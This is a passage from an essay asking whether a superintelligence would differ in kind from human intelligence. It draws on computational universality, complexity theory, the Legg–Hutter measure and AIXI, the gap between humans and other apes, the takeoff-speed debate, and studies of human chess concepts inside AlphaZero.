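4. So a person could understand anything that any mind understands.

Step 4 doesn't follow from step 3. The philosopher John Searle imagined a man in a room who answers questions in Chinese by following a rule book. The man doesn't understand Chinese, though perhaps the man, the book and the paper together do. Similarly, one contributor to *david deutsch on universal explainers and ai* says he could have learned to shuffle the symbols of Boolean logic in kindergarten, but he wouldn't have known why he was doing it or been able to work out again any part he forgot.

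A defender of Deutsch objects in the thread that Deutsch never equated computing with explaining. This seems right, since he treats them as separate kinds of universality. But if they are separate, the universality of computers is little evidence that humans are universal explainers, and that claim needs its own support.

One of Deutsch's two objections is that a realm only superhumans can explain would be supernatural, and if we allow that, he says, we might as well have kept the myth of Persephone. This is a good objection to a realm nobody can test, but people could test an AI's predictions. If it made surprising predictions that proved correct year after year, they would have evidence that some explanation existed, even if nobody could follow it.

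The other support comes from the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that knowledge grows when people propose bold guesses and then try to refute them. Deutsch (2019) writes that, by Popper's argument, all thinking entities must create explanatory knowledge in fundamentally the same way. This is some reason to expect humans and AIs to share a method, but they could still get different results if one can form guesses that the other can't.

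Deutsch could correctly answer that people can form any conjecture, because they can write down any string of symbols. But there are about 10^143 strings of just 100 letters and spaces, so someone who had to search through them for an explanation would never find it.

### How general human thinking is

Some people argue that because human minds are universal, a superintelligence would just be a very clever human with a faster brain and a bigger memory. One objection is that it's unclear which humans are universal, since some adults never master decimals, however long they study. If universality is all or nothing, there must be a sharp line between the people who have it and the people who don't, and nobody can say where it is. If it comes in degrees, some other mind could have more of it than the cleverest human. A defender can reply that nearly everyone can follow simple rules on paper,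 but this shows only that nearly everyone can compute, which was not in dispute.

Universality also depends on the domain. A notation that can express every whole number may have no way to write a half, and someone who had never encountered fractions wouldn't notice the gap. Human language may likewise have gaps that its speakers don't notice.

Another reply is that differences in degree can add up. Suppose a person makes a mistake in 5% of the steps of a plan and a machine in 0.000001% of them. The person has about a 0.6% chance of completing 100 steps without a mistake, while the machine has a 99% chance of completing a million. People can check their work, so this comparison overstates the machine's advantage. Still, some plans are so long that only a very reliable mind could carry them out.

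In *Human ≠ AGI*, the computer scientist Yampolskiy (2020) goes further and denies that humans are general intelligences. He defines an agent as general if it can learn anything that another agent can learn. He lists things that people can't learn to do but that programs already do, such as predicting a person's age, sex and smoking habits from photographs of the retina. He also quotes a thought experiment by the AI researcher Yann LeCun. LeCun is certain that if someone cut a baby's optic nerve and reconnected its roughly one million fibres in a random order, the child would never learn to see as well as other people, because the brain's visual wiring depends on which fibres are neighbours.

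The example is convincing as a point about brains, but it doesn't refute universality. A patient person could record the signals and work out which fibres belonged together, since neighbouring points in a scene tend to have similar brightness. There are about 5 × 10^11 pairs of fibres, so comparing them at one pair a second would take about 16,000 years, though a computer could do it quickly. The child could then learn what was in the room from a printout, but still wouldn't see the room. So scrambling the nerve doesn't change what the child could work out, but it takes away an immediate grasp that calculation doesn't restore.

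Yampolskiy has in mind people without computers, which is a debatable restriction. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, asks why pencil and paper should be a legitimate aid if a computer is not, and there is no obvious answer. Allowing every aid would let people meet any challenge by switching on a superintelligence, which is why Genewein and colleagues limited their imaginary experts to the technology of 2010. But without any aids, an ordinary person can't reliably multiply two ten-digit numbers. A claim about what humans can do is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which aids they have.

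### Feasible and infeasible problems

Computability theory is concerned only with whether a procedure would ever finish. Aaronson, a computer scientist, supposes that two people will exchange at most 10^20 bits of conversation in their lives. A table could then list every way their conversation could have gone so far, with a suitable reply beside each. The table would be far too big for the observable universe, but it would be finite, so a computer could in principle use it to imitate anyone. A finite table could also match a superintelligence perfectly on any task of limited length, so computability doesn't distinguish superintelligence from human intelligence on such tasks.

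Complexity theory instead studies how the number of steps a method takes grows with n, the size of the problem. Theorists call a method efficient if the steps grow no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³, and inefficient if they grow exponentially, like 2^n. Multiplying two n-digit numbers by the school method takes about n² steps. For the reverse task, splitting an n-digit number into its prime factors, no one has published an efficient method for ordinary computers, and much of the encryption on the internet is secure only if none exists.

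Aaronson argues that gaps like the one between efficient and exponential methods are so large that we should count them as qualitative. He compares reading a 400-page book with reading every *possible* 400-page book. He considers this gap more useful than smaller or larger ones. Small gaps, such as a factor of two, depend on details of the equipment. The gap between finite and infinite is too coarse to capture differences we care about, such as the difference between finding a solution and checking one.

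Some differences in practice seem to count as differences in kind, because more help or time can't make up for them. A mind that needs a week for a job another mind does in an hour can still finish by hiring help or waiting. But if it needs 2^n steps where the other needs n², then for large n no amount of help or waiting will be enough. The two minds have the same reach only in the sense that both could finish with unlimited time and resources.

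However, Aaronson's distinction applies to problems and methods, and applying it to minds takes a further argument. Two minds differ in this way only if one has an efficient method that the other lacks. Once somebody has found a method, they can usually write it down, and then anyone with a computer can use it. The gap would last only if people could neither find the method themselves nor get it from someone else. There is also no sign that brains or machines can efficiently solve the problems that theorists call intractable. Aaronson notes that these problems seem to be at least as hard for humans as for computers.

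Some problems, such as jigsaws and large sudokus, have solutions that are hard to find but easy to check. Theorists call the class of problems whose solutions can be checked efficiently NP, and the class that a computer can solve efficiently P. Most believe that P and NP are different, though nobody has published a generally accepted proof. If they are wrong, a machine might be able to find proofs almost as easily as people check them. In 1956 the logician Kurt Gödel pointed out that such a machine could take over mathematicians' work on yes-or-no questions. A superintelligence that came anywhere near this would far outdo people at finding proofs, but people or their computers could still check each one, so even a vast practical difference need not put its work beyond human comprehension.

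### Why better methods count for more than speed

Exponential growth also limits how much a superintelligence could gain from speed. If a search takes 2^n steps and a machine can handle n up to 60, a machine a million times faster can handle n up to about 80, because a million is about 2^20. The table shows the effect of the same speed-up on other problems.

| Steps for a problem of size n | What a millionfold speed-up does to the largest manageable n |
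|---|---|
| n | Multiplies it by 1,000,000 |
| n² | Multiplies it by 1,000 |
| n³ | Multiplies it by 100 |
| 2^n | Adds about 20 |

A better method can do far more. Aaronson gives the example of the pigeonhole principle, which says that 1,001 pigeons can't fit into 1,000 holes with at most one pigeon in each. A standard puzzle-solving program given this as a logic puzzle tries one arrangement after another, and would take an exponential number of steps. A person works more slowly than the program but solves the puzzle at once by noticing that there are more pigeons than holes.

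Genewein and colleagues similarly argue that, in practice, giving more computing power to a brute-force search fails in nearly every realistic domain, including chess. They attribute the breakthroughs in AI to more efficient search, for example through learned estimates of how good a position is, which let a program skip most of the possibilities. If this is right, the speed of digital hardware is weaker evidence for a difference in kind than it seems. A case for such a difference would have to rest on better ideas, and a sped-up human brain might have those too, since it would have more time to think of them.

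Complexity theorists usually describe the worst case, but Genewein and colleagues note that approximate solutions are often good enough and take a small fraction of the computation that the worst case requires. A delivery company, for example, can use a short route even if it isn't the shortest. Also, most of the supposed barriers are conjectures. Genewein and colleagues mention that in 2026 AI systems produced "candidate refutations" of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that certain logic puzzles need exponentially many steps in the worst case. Nobody has established how far clever methods can go, and a correct refutation would be a reminder of that, though it would leave open whether P equals NP.

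### The Legg–Hutter measure

*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) defines the measure of intelligence that DeepMind's researchers use as a guide. At each turn, an agent acts and its environment returns an observation and a numerical reward. In one example, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and keeps the coins if it is right. An agent π's score, Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), is a weighted sum of its expected reward V in every environment μ that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes μ, and each extra bit halves the environment's weight. This length depends on which universal machine runs the program, so the measure requires choosing one, called the reference machine.

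There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have equal weight. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight because they think that intelligence includes a preference for simple explanations. Most people would continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. A fourth-degree polynomial fits the same four numbers and gives 58, but that answer would be wrong on an intelligence test.

A simple example has only two environments, with invented description lengths. One rewards the agent for alternating between two buttons and takes 3 bits to describe, so its weight is 1/8. The other rewards the agent only for planning several moves ahead and takes 6 bits, so its weight is 1/64. Two agents act in both environments.

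| | Reward in the button game | Reward in the planning game | Υ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent X | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9/8 = 0.1125 |
| Agent Y | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8/8 + 0.8/64 = 0.1125 |

The agents have the same score, although X can't plan. The tie also depends on the reference machine. If the planning game took 3 bits to describe on another machine and the button game took 6, Y would score eight times as much as X. Legg and Hutter accept that changing the reference machine can change the ranking of agents, but they expect the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if the machine is simple.

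Broadly competent agents score well on this measure. Legg and Hutter rank Deep Blue below a very basic program that keeps a table of which action tends to bring reward after which observation, because Deep Blue can only play chess and the basic program gains a little reward in almost every environment. But *Measurements of collective machine intelligence* (2013) criticizes the measure for giving the simplest problems a very high weight. As a result, even an enormous lead at one complicated task hardly affects the total.

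Nobody knows where humans fall on the universal intelligence scale. The definition can't be used to score real agents directly, because no program can calculate the Kolmogorov complexity K of every environment (*An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, 2011). Legg and Hutter suspect that people might not do very well compared with some learning programs, since so much of the brain is specialised for handling human senses. Yampolskiy suggests that a system combining all the AI abilities of 2020 would already have outscored any single person, but nobody has tested this guess.

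### AIXI and the single scale

The agent with the highest possible score on Legg and Hutter's measure is AIXI, which Hutter defined before they published the measure. AIXI treats every computable environment as a hypothesis about which environment it is in, and starts by giving simpler ones more weight. After each observation, it raises the weight of the hypotheses that predicted the observation well and lowers the weight of the others. It then uses these weights to calculate the average reward each possible course of action would bring across all the hypotheses, and takes the first step of the best one. AIXI follows this same procedure however much its beliefs change, which matters for the claim that a superintelligence must modify itself.

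AIXI scores highest because it maximises the same weighted average that is used as the score. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) specifies that this holds when AIXI and the measure use the same reference machine. AIXI won't do best in every environment, since any learner can be unlucky. No computer could run it, because no computer can calculate its weights. Genewein and colleagues describe computable programs that approach AIXI as they get more computing power, but the brute-force versions need very rapidly growing amounts of computing power for steady gains.

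Every agent, from one that acts at random up to AIXI, has a score, so humans and superintelligences are on the same continuum. They could still differ in kind, because the two toy agents had the same score although only one of them could plan.

AIXI itself is a better counterexample. It is on the same scale as every other agent, but if the Church–Turing thesis is true, no person or computer could do what it does, however long they had. That is a clear difference in reach, so two agents can share the scale and still differ in kind. The example doesn't support the view that a superintelligence would have greater reach than ours, though, because AIXI's reach depends on its being incomputable, which also makes it impossible to build.

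### Limits on any intelligence

Some limits are logical, and the best known is the halting problem. Suppose a program H could always determine whether any given program would eventually stop. A programmer could then write a program D that runs H on D's own code. If H predicts that D will stop, D runs forever, and otherwise D stops. H is wrong about D either way, so H can't exist. A superintelligence could still settle many individual cases that people can't.

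Gödel's incompleteness theorem is, roughly, that any consistent set of mathematical axioms that is rich enough for arithmetic, and that a program could list, leaves some true statements unproved. The physicist Roger Penrose has used this to argue that human mathematicians can see truths that a machine bound by fixed rules can't prove. If he were right, humans would differ in kind from computers, but the difference would be in our favour. Aaronson and most critics are unconvinced. The argument assumes that a computer must reason within rules known to be free of error, but human mathematicians make mistakes, and a computer could be allowed to make them too.

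Physics adds further limits, several of which Genewein and colleagues list. No signal travels faster than light, so a mind spread around the Earth would need about 0.07 seconds to send a message from one side to the other. A single fast chip could do some 70 trillion operations in that time, so the parts of such a mind might have to work rather independently. Erasing a bit of information at room temperature takes at least about 3 × 10^−21 joules, which is very little energy but adds up if a machine erases enough bits.

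Physics also limits the speed of computation. The physicist Hans Bremermann estimated that a kilogram of matter can process at most about 10^50 bits a second, which is far beyond any brain or chip. A computer with the mass of the Earth, running at that limit for the present age of the universe, would complete about 2^307 steps. This is a negligible fraction of the steps needed for a brute-force search through the 2^1000 possible proofs of 1,000 bits. Neither a person nor a superintelligence could finish that search, so both would have to look for a better method.

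Other limits come from the world a mind is trying to learn about. No one can measure the atmosphere exactly, and small errors grow, so even a superintelligence could not forecast the weather in detail years ahead. Genewein and colleagues add that experiments have to run in real time when nobody can simulate them precisely enough. To find out whether a drug taken at forty prevents dementia at eighty, a superintelligence would have to simulate ageing human bodies very accurately or wait forty years.

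## What the gap between humans and other apes shows

Logic and physics leave plenty of room for minds above ours. People who expect a superintelligence to differ from humans in kind often point to a gap that already exists, the one between humans and the other great apes. Their argument goes like this:

1. Humans and chimpanzees had a common ancestor some six million years ago, and only a fairly small biological change separates their brains.
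2. Because of that change, humans can do science and land on the moon, and chimpanzees can't.
3. So a further change of similar size could produce a mind as far above humans as humans are above chimpanzees.

Bostrom uses the gap between humans and other apes as a measure of quality superintelligence. In *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, Yudkowsky and Soares use it to argue that another such gap could open between humans and more intelligent minds.

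A chimpanzee would never learn algebra, however much time and paper it had, so humans and chimpanzees differ in what they can learn. What this suggests about superintelligence depends on the cause of the difference. If humans gained a new kind of mental mechanism, an AI might gain one that humans lack. If humans only got more of what apes have, an AI might get more still. But if most of the difference comes from knowledge that people have accumulated over generations, the comparison with AI is much weaker, because developers already train AI on that knowledge.

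### Evidence that humans have a new kind of machinery

Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli (2008), in *Darwin’s mistake*, argue that only humans can reason about relations between relations. Many animals can see that two objects look alike. Preschool children can also see that a bird is to its nest as a dog is to its doghouse, though a nest looks nothing like a doghouse. Penn and colleagues think that analogy, logic, and ideas about hidden causes (such as forces and other people's thoughts) all depend on this ability, so lacking it would affect nearly everything an animal thinks about.

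The obvious objection is that animals have passed tests of exactly this. In one test, an animal that sees a pair of identical objects, AA, has to choose BB over CD, and an animal that sees two different objects, EF, has to choose GH over JJ. Three orangutans and a gorilla with no language training passed a version of this test, and baboons and pigeons have passed versions with larger groups of objects.

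Penn and colleagues reply that an animal can pass the test without any concept of sameness, just by estimating how much variety the first display has and picking the display with a similar amount. A standard measure of variety is entropy, which is 0 bits for a set of identical icons and log₂ n bits for n icons that are all different. Sixteen different icons have an entropy of 4 bits, but two have only 1 bit, which is harder to tell from 0. So animals that rely on variety should do worse with pairs.

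A 2001 test by Joël Fagot and colleagues supports this. Two baboons and two people learned the matching task with sets of 16 icons, and could then do it with new icons. When the experimenters cut the sample set to two icons, the people's performance hardly changed. The baboons did as well as before when the two icons were the same, but fell to chance when they were different.

This clever result comes from only two baboons, which are monkeys, not apes. It shows how those baboons solved the problem, but it doesn't show that no ape could solve it another way. Penn and colleagues nonetheless say there is compelling evidence that animals lack the ability. The psychologist Edward Wasserman, whose experiments with pigeons and baboons supplied much of the evidence about variety, disagreed. In *On possible discontinuities between human and nonhuman minds* (2008), he suggests that they may be too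 quick to dismiss what animals can do. According to *Discontinuity between human and nonhuman minds?* (Bownds, 2008), most of the other published replies were also hostile, and several cited flexible reasoning about relations in dolphins and birds.

Some critics accept the gap but doubt that it comes from the brain alone. Gentner and Christie (2008) agree that relational ability is a central reason why people are so smart, but think it grows together with language. Children use analogy to learn words, and words then help them notice more relations. Lupyan (2008), in *Taking symbols for granted?*, finds the evidence about animals convincing and asks whether external symbol systems produced the difference. Chimpanzees that had used plastic tokens as symbols passed the matching test with pairs, which supports this idea. But the orangutans and the gorilla passed without tokens, so symbols can't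 be essential for that test.

Several recent studies have made the gap look narrower. Mélissa Berthet, Martin Surbeck and Simon Townsend reported in *Science* in 2025 that wild bonobos combine calls so that one seems to modify the meaning of the other, roughly as "small" in "small elephant" means small for an elephant. In the same journal that year, Hanna Schleihauf and colleagues reported that chimpanzees guessing which of two boxes held food changed their minds when they got stronger evidence for the other box. The chimpanzees also took account of signs that an earlier clue was misleading. In 2026 Amalia Bastos and Christopher Krupenye reported that Kanzi, a bonobo trained to use symbols, could usually keep track of which cup held imaginary juice.

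The box experiment is the hardest result for Penn and colleagues to explain, because judging that one fact undermines another looks like reasoning about a relation between relations. They could answer that the chimpanzees had learned some simpler rule, such as ignoring a rattle after seeing a stone. The evidence from Kanzi comes from a single animal with a very unusual upbringing. Even so, these results make it harder to maintain that apes have none of the relevant mechanisms.

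### Evidence that humans have more of the same

Charles Darwin thought the difference between human and animal minds was one of degree, but still large. Penn (2011), in *why are we so odd?!*, quotes a passage from *The Descent of Man* (1871) in which Darwin calls the difference "enormous" and says it would still be "immense" if people had improved an ape as much as they have improved the dog.

Neuron counts fit this view fairly well. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel estimates the number of neurons in a brain by dissolving the tissue into an even suspension and counting the cell nuclei in small samples. In *The Human Brain in Numbers* (2009), she reported that a human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly the number expected for a primate brain of that size. About 16 billion of them are in the cerebral cortex. She estimates that a chimpanzee's cortex has around 6 billion.

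Her method also gives a possible answer to Bostrom's point that elephants and whales probably have more raw computing power than people. An African elephant has about three times as many neurons as a person, but nearly all of them are in the cerebellum, and its cortex has only about 5.6 billion. Whales are harder to explain. In 2014, a team using a different counting method reported that a long-finned pilot whale has about 37 billion neurons in its neocortex, far more than a person. If that is right, the number of cortical neurons alone can't explain why people are more intelligent.

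Cantlon and Piantadosi (2024), in *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity*, argue that the human advantage is a general increase in the capacity to process information and to share it among systems such as memory, attention and learning. They think the evidence for special human abilities doesn't distinguish those abilities from this general increase. The matching test may be an example, because comparing two pairs means keeping track of four objects, and an animal with a smaller memory might fail even if its mind worked the same way as ours. In Carnegie Mellon University's *Rethinking What Makes Human Intelligence Unique*, Piantadosi criticises "silver bullet" theories that trace human intelligence to a single cognitive change, and Cantlon says people underestimate how far small quantitative changes can lead.

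The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives an example of how a difference in degree can become a difference in kind. To recognise the pattern ABAB, an animal has to remember at least four items. An animal that can remember only three will never recognise the pattern, however much time it has.

Whether humans differ from other apes in degree or in kind therefore matters less to the analogy than it seems. Even if the difference is only one of degree, as Cantlon and Piantadosi argue, a mind with far more capacity than ours might recognise patterns that we can't. But people can work on paper, so the analogy would apply only to patterns that a mind must take in all at once.

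### What young children can do that apes can't

The best-known direct comparison is *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (Herrmann, Call and colleagues, 2007), which tested two hypotheses. If people are simply cleverer than apes all round, young children should beat apes by about the same margin on every sort of task. If people are instead especially good at learning from one another, children should be about level with apes on physical problems and well ahead on social ones.

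The team tested 106 chimpanzees in African sanctuaries, 32 orangutans in Indonesia and 105 German children aged two and a half. The children had been talking for about a year but hadn't started school. Each participant spent three to five hours on 16 kinds of task. In a typical physical task, an experimenter hid a reward and then moved its container, and the participant had to find the reward. In the social learning task, the participant watched someone solve a problem with no obvious solution and then tried to solve it.

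| Share of correct responses | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Physical tasks overall** | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Space | 71% | 71% | 60% |
| Quantities | 67% | 68% | 63% |
| Causality | 65% | 66% | 55% |
| **Social tasks overall** | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Social learning | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Communication | 72% | 57% | 55% |
| Understanding others' goals and perceptions | 65% | 40% | 36% |

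Humans are far better than other apes at social learning. Herrmann and colleagues conclude that humans have evolved special skills for taking part in a culture, and that children use these skills to acquire most of the other abilities that apes lack.

The tie on physical tasks is less secure than it looks because it depends heavily on one task, in which participants had a single chance to use a stick to reach a reward. Chimpanzees succeeded 74% of the time and children only 23%. The children were clearly ahead on the other three causality tasks. Without the stick task, the children's physical average would be about 73% and the chimpanzees' about 67%. Participants could also score by guessing on 90% of the physical tasks but only a third of the social ones, and guessing tends to hide differences in ability. Herrmann and colleagues mention another explanation, that humans might be special in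 understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's thoughts. That would be much closer to the view of Penn and colleagues.

Age also complicates the comparison, because the chimpanzees were ten years old on average and apes grow up faster than people. Cantlon told Nautilus magazine that a one-year-old monkey is as good at some number tasks as a three-year-old child. A tie between toddlers and mostly much older apes doesn't show that the two species have the same general ability. Testing older children wouldn't solve this, because they would have learned a great deal from adults, and the researchers were trying to exclude the effects of that learning.

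The study is strong evidence that children are far better than other apes at learning from others from an early age, but weaker evidence that this is the only important difference.

### If culture did most of the work

In Harvard Magazine's *What Makes Humans Smart?* (2023), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues for a version of the cultural explanation, in which human brilliance comes more from sharing information across communities and generations than from individual intelligence. His book *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) describes how the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills starved in the Australian interior in 1861. They had large modern brains and ate the same fern, nardoo, that local people lived on, but they didn't know how to prepare it safely.

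An extreme form of this view is that a child who grew up alone on a desert island would reason much like an ape. Michael Tomasello, one of Herrmann's co-authors, has suggested that the difference would be small, but Penn and colleagues think it would be large. Nobody can ethically do the experiment. *When does cultural transmission favour or instead substitute for general intelligence?* (2017), a commentary, raises a puzzle for the view that culture made our ancestors' brains cleverer, because an animal that can copy others has less need to work things out for itself. Holekamp and Miikkulainen object that an account of how general intelligence evolved should work for every species that has it, and they find the cultural hypothesis of limited use for this.

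Even so, culture must explain a large part of the gap. People with brains about the size of ours lived for more than 200,000 years before anyone farmed. During that time, humans had language, fire and better tools than chimpanzees, but no algebra or rockets. In the analogy's second premise, a small biological change accounts for all of today's differences, including those that took thousands of generations of learning.

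Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues against using human evolution to predict a sudden jump in AI abilities. Animals learn a great deal, but nearly all of it is lost when they die, and their offspring inherit only their genes. Humans got around this by teaching their children, which made an enormous difference. AI developers have never had this problem, because they can keep a trained network and train the next one on the same text. Language models learn from the written record of human culture from the start, so they can't repeat the human jump by starting to learn from it.

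AI systems might still gain from sharing knowledge better than people do. In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo describes work by Hannah Lewis and Kevin Laland on how accurately animals copy skills. If each generation has a probability p of copying a skill correctly, the skill lasts for 1/(1 − p) generations on average. At 90% accuracy it lasts ten generations, and at 95% it lasts twenty. Computers can copy data almost perfectly, so a skill passed between AI systems would last for an extremely large number of generations on average. But people already preserve a lot of knowledge in books, and a reader of Ngo's post pointed out that copying each skill more accurately doesn't necessarily increase the number of skills anyone can copy.

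A society of AIs that accumulated knowledge much faster than humans would soon be far ahead of us in practice. It would differ from us in reach only if people couldn't learn what the AIs had discovered, and culture alone gives no reason to expect that.

### If humans crossed a threshold

The human advantage might instead come from a threshold that a species either crosses or doesn't. The archaeologist John Hoffecker suggests one by applying to human thought in general what Noam Chomsky and colleagues call "discrete infinity", the capacity to make endlessly many expressions from a limited set of parts. If this is what separates us from apes, there may be no second threshold to cross, since nothing can make more than endlessly many expressions. This argument is similar to the argument from universality, but is based on biology.

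Hoffecker also notes that the songs of male humpback whales have discrete infinity. Whales haven't developed science, so discrete infinity can't be enough on its own, and another mind might have more of whatever else humans needed.

The ability that Penn and colleagues describe is somewhat better evidence for a single threshold. Someone who can think about a relation between relations can also think about relations between those, using notation when they get too complicated. There is no obvious level at which an entirely new ability would become necessary. But people might be no better than Nagel's nine-year-olds at telling what they lack, so this is only weak evidence that humans aren't missing anything.

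### Christiano and Yudkowsky on what evolution was selecting for

The best-known dispute over the analogy is about speed. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) argues that AI will probably improve quickly but continuously, and that the human case doesn't refute this. Evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for technology, science or the accumulation of culture, so it could have missed simple changes that would have made them much better at these things. Evolution can't look ahead, and it acts mainly on individuals, who may gain little from passing on knowledge even if the whole group benefits. Once human ancestors began to benefit from these skills, the skills could improve very quickly. AI developers are always trying to make their systems more useful, so Christiano expects them to find such changes as they go along.

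One of Ngo's readers offered the analogy of a physics student who learns abstract algebra to understand relativity, and picks it up unusually fast because of all the mathematics he already knows. His ability at algebra jumps suddenly, but only because he hadn't been trying to learn it before.

In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a written exchange, Yudkowsky argues that the chimpanzee example is informative even though he agrees that evolution wasn't trying to make chimpanzees useful. Evolution adds only a few genes at a time, and humans gained a great many abilities at once, so a small addition to a chimpanzee-like brain must be able to produce much wider abilities. Brains that evolution selected for making handaxes and outwitting other people turned out to be capable of building nuclear power stations. He also argues that having most of the ingredients may produce very little of the result.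 He estimates that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the human "brain tech" but far less than 10% of the human effect on the world.

Yudkowsky is right that the example still matters despite Christiano's explanation, because a small change led to very general abilities, whatever evolution was selecting for. But the more general human brains are, the less the example supports a second gap of the same kind. If, as he points out, a brain that evolved to make handaxes can learn nuclear physics with no further biological change, it may also be able to learn much of what a superintelligence would discover.

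Ngo isn't fully convinced by Christiano, because developers can overlook simple improvements too. Researchers neglected neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a 1969 book about the limits of simple networks. Ngo very tentatively gives a 50% chance that simple changes would make chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture, and a 30% chance that people will continually pursue every simple but powerful improvement to AI. Readers commenting on his post disagreed about whether the first claim, if true, would support Christiano or Yudkowsky, which suggests that the analogy is too vague to settle much about speed.

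Knowing whether AI will improve smoothly or suddenly wouldn't settle whether superintelligence would differ in kind from human intelligence. Smooth improvement could still lead to abilities that people could never have, and a sudden jump could produce an AI that only did human work much faster.

### How much one example can establish

The human case shows that a fairly small change to a brain, followed by a long period of learning, can produce an enormous gap. But a single example cannot establish how often such changes have this effect, and this one was not selected at random, since only a species on the upper side of such a gap could write about it.

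A second example would help a lot. Ngo imagines breeding monkeys for many generations, choosing those that seemed to be making the most progress towards a technological civilisation, to see whether they would improve more smoothly than our ancestors did. He leans slightly towards thinking they wouldn't. The experiment would take far too long, and even a clear result would apply only to brains that grow from genes.

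The analogy also leaves out that a superintelligence that wanted to teach us something would have a much easier job than a person trying to teach an ape. People can't explain algebra to a chimpanzee, partly because chimpanzees have no language, and the chimpanzees in Herrmann's study learned from a demonstration only a tenth of the time. People are very good at learning from others, and today's AI systems already use human languages. A superintelligence might still be unable to teach us some things.

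## Experiments on systems that already outperform people

Nobody can yet test whether a superintelligence could teach people its ideas, but researchers can test something similar with board games. Programs have beaten the best human players at chess for about twenty years and at Go since 2016. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) lists three reasons a program might outperform people. It may simply compute more, reason in new ways about things people already know, or know things they don't. The first would support only a difference in practice. The other two would support a difference in workings and, if people couldn't learn the new ideas, a difference in comprehensibility as well.

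The best-known candidate for a new idea is move 37 of AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol in 2016. AlphaGo, an earlier DeepMind program, had learned partly from human games, and it estimated the chance of a human choosing that move at about 1 in 10,000. The move surprised Lee and the commentators, which is good evidence that people hadn't thought of it. But players could study it afterwards and see what it achieved, so it gives little reason to think the idea was beyond human understanding.

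### Human concepts inside AlphaZero

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search procedure. Given a position, the network assigns each possible move a probability and estimates who will win. The search procedure uses those numbers to explore the most promising continuations. The network starts with random weights and learns only from games the program plays against itself. This makes it a useful test case for whether a system can develop human concepts without learning from human examples, since a network trained on human text may have those concepts simply because the text contains them.

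McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, looked for human chess concepts in the activations of AlphaZero's neural network, the numbers that each layer passes to the next. They tried to predict each concept from a simple weighted sum of one layer's activations. One concept was whether a player still has both bishops, and others came from the scoring rules of Stockfish, a conventional chess program. They fitted the weights on up to 100,000 positions and tested them on new ones. They could predict many human concepts with good though imperfect accuracy, and for many of them the predictions were much less accurate when based on the raw board or an untrained network.

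The team also tried using only the number of each kind of piece to predict AlphaZero's estimate of who would win. The weights that worked best settled near the values in beginners' books, where a queen is worth about nine pawns. AlphaZero learned the value of pieces early and about king safety and mobility later, roughly the order in which people learn them.

AlphaZero's choice of first moves developed differently from that of human players. It began by giving all 20 possible first moves equal probability, then favored fewer of them. In recorded human games from before 1800, nearly everyone opened by moving the king's pawn two squares, and later players tried a wider range of first moves. McGrath and colleagues don't know why the two histories differ. One possible reason is that the human records come mostly from fairly expert players, while AlphaZero's include its time as a beginner.

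AlphaZero's preferred moves also vary between training runs. The team trained it four times from different random weights and compared its preferred replies in the Ruy Lopez, a famous opening. Two of the networks gave one reply a probability of about 90%, and the other two gave a different reply a probability nearly as high. Human experts now consider the replies equally good. Some differences in how systems work therefore arise by chance in training, and are not evidence that one mind is of a higher kind than another.

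Finding a concept in AlphaZero's activations, as the study did, doesn't show that AlphaZero uses it to choose moves. Most of the patterns that an automatic method picked out in the later layers also remain unexplained. Accuracy in detecting human concepts typically stopped rising about halfway through the network, so the later layers may be selecting a move or representing ideas that people have no name for.

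Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, prefer the second explanation. They studied a different network, which plays at grandmaster level without any search but isn't superhuman. From the network's early layers, they could detect whether a position showed a given human concept with up to 85% accuracy. From a late layer, accuracy was only 50–65%, where guessing would give 50%. They conclude that the network drifts towards "alien representations". The results don't support a conclusion that strong, because a network that has finished assessing the centre of the board and is now comparing two moves may no longer need to keep "control of the centre" in an easily readable form. The same might be true of a grandmaster's brain just before a move.

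### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Schut and colleagues looked for the missing ideas directly. They treated a concept as a direction in the space of a layer's activations, so that a position has more of the concept the further its activations lie in that direction. To find one, they went through these steps:

1. They looked for positions where two versions of AlphaZero of slightly different strength preferred different moves, so that the ideas involved would probably be ones the program learned late.
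2. From AlphaZero's search in such a position, they took the line of play it preferred and some inferior lines it had considered.
3. They then looked for a direction v along which the preferred line always scored at least as high as the inferior ones.

In symbols, they minimised ‖v‖₁, the sum of the absolute sizes of v's entries, subject to

v · z⁺(t) ≥ v · z⁻(t) for every move t,

where z⁺ stands for the activations along the preferred line and z⁻ for those along an inferior one. Keeping ‖v‖₁ small gives a direction that depends on few of the network's numbers. When the point of a plan is to prevent something, the inequality goes the other way.

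This produces many directions, most of them useless or already familiar. The researchers first filtered them by whether they could be taught. For each concept, the student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the full program in fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating that concept. They trained the student on some of those positions and tested it on others. If it improved more than a student trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games, they kept the concept. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.

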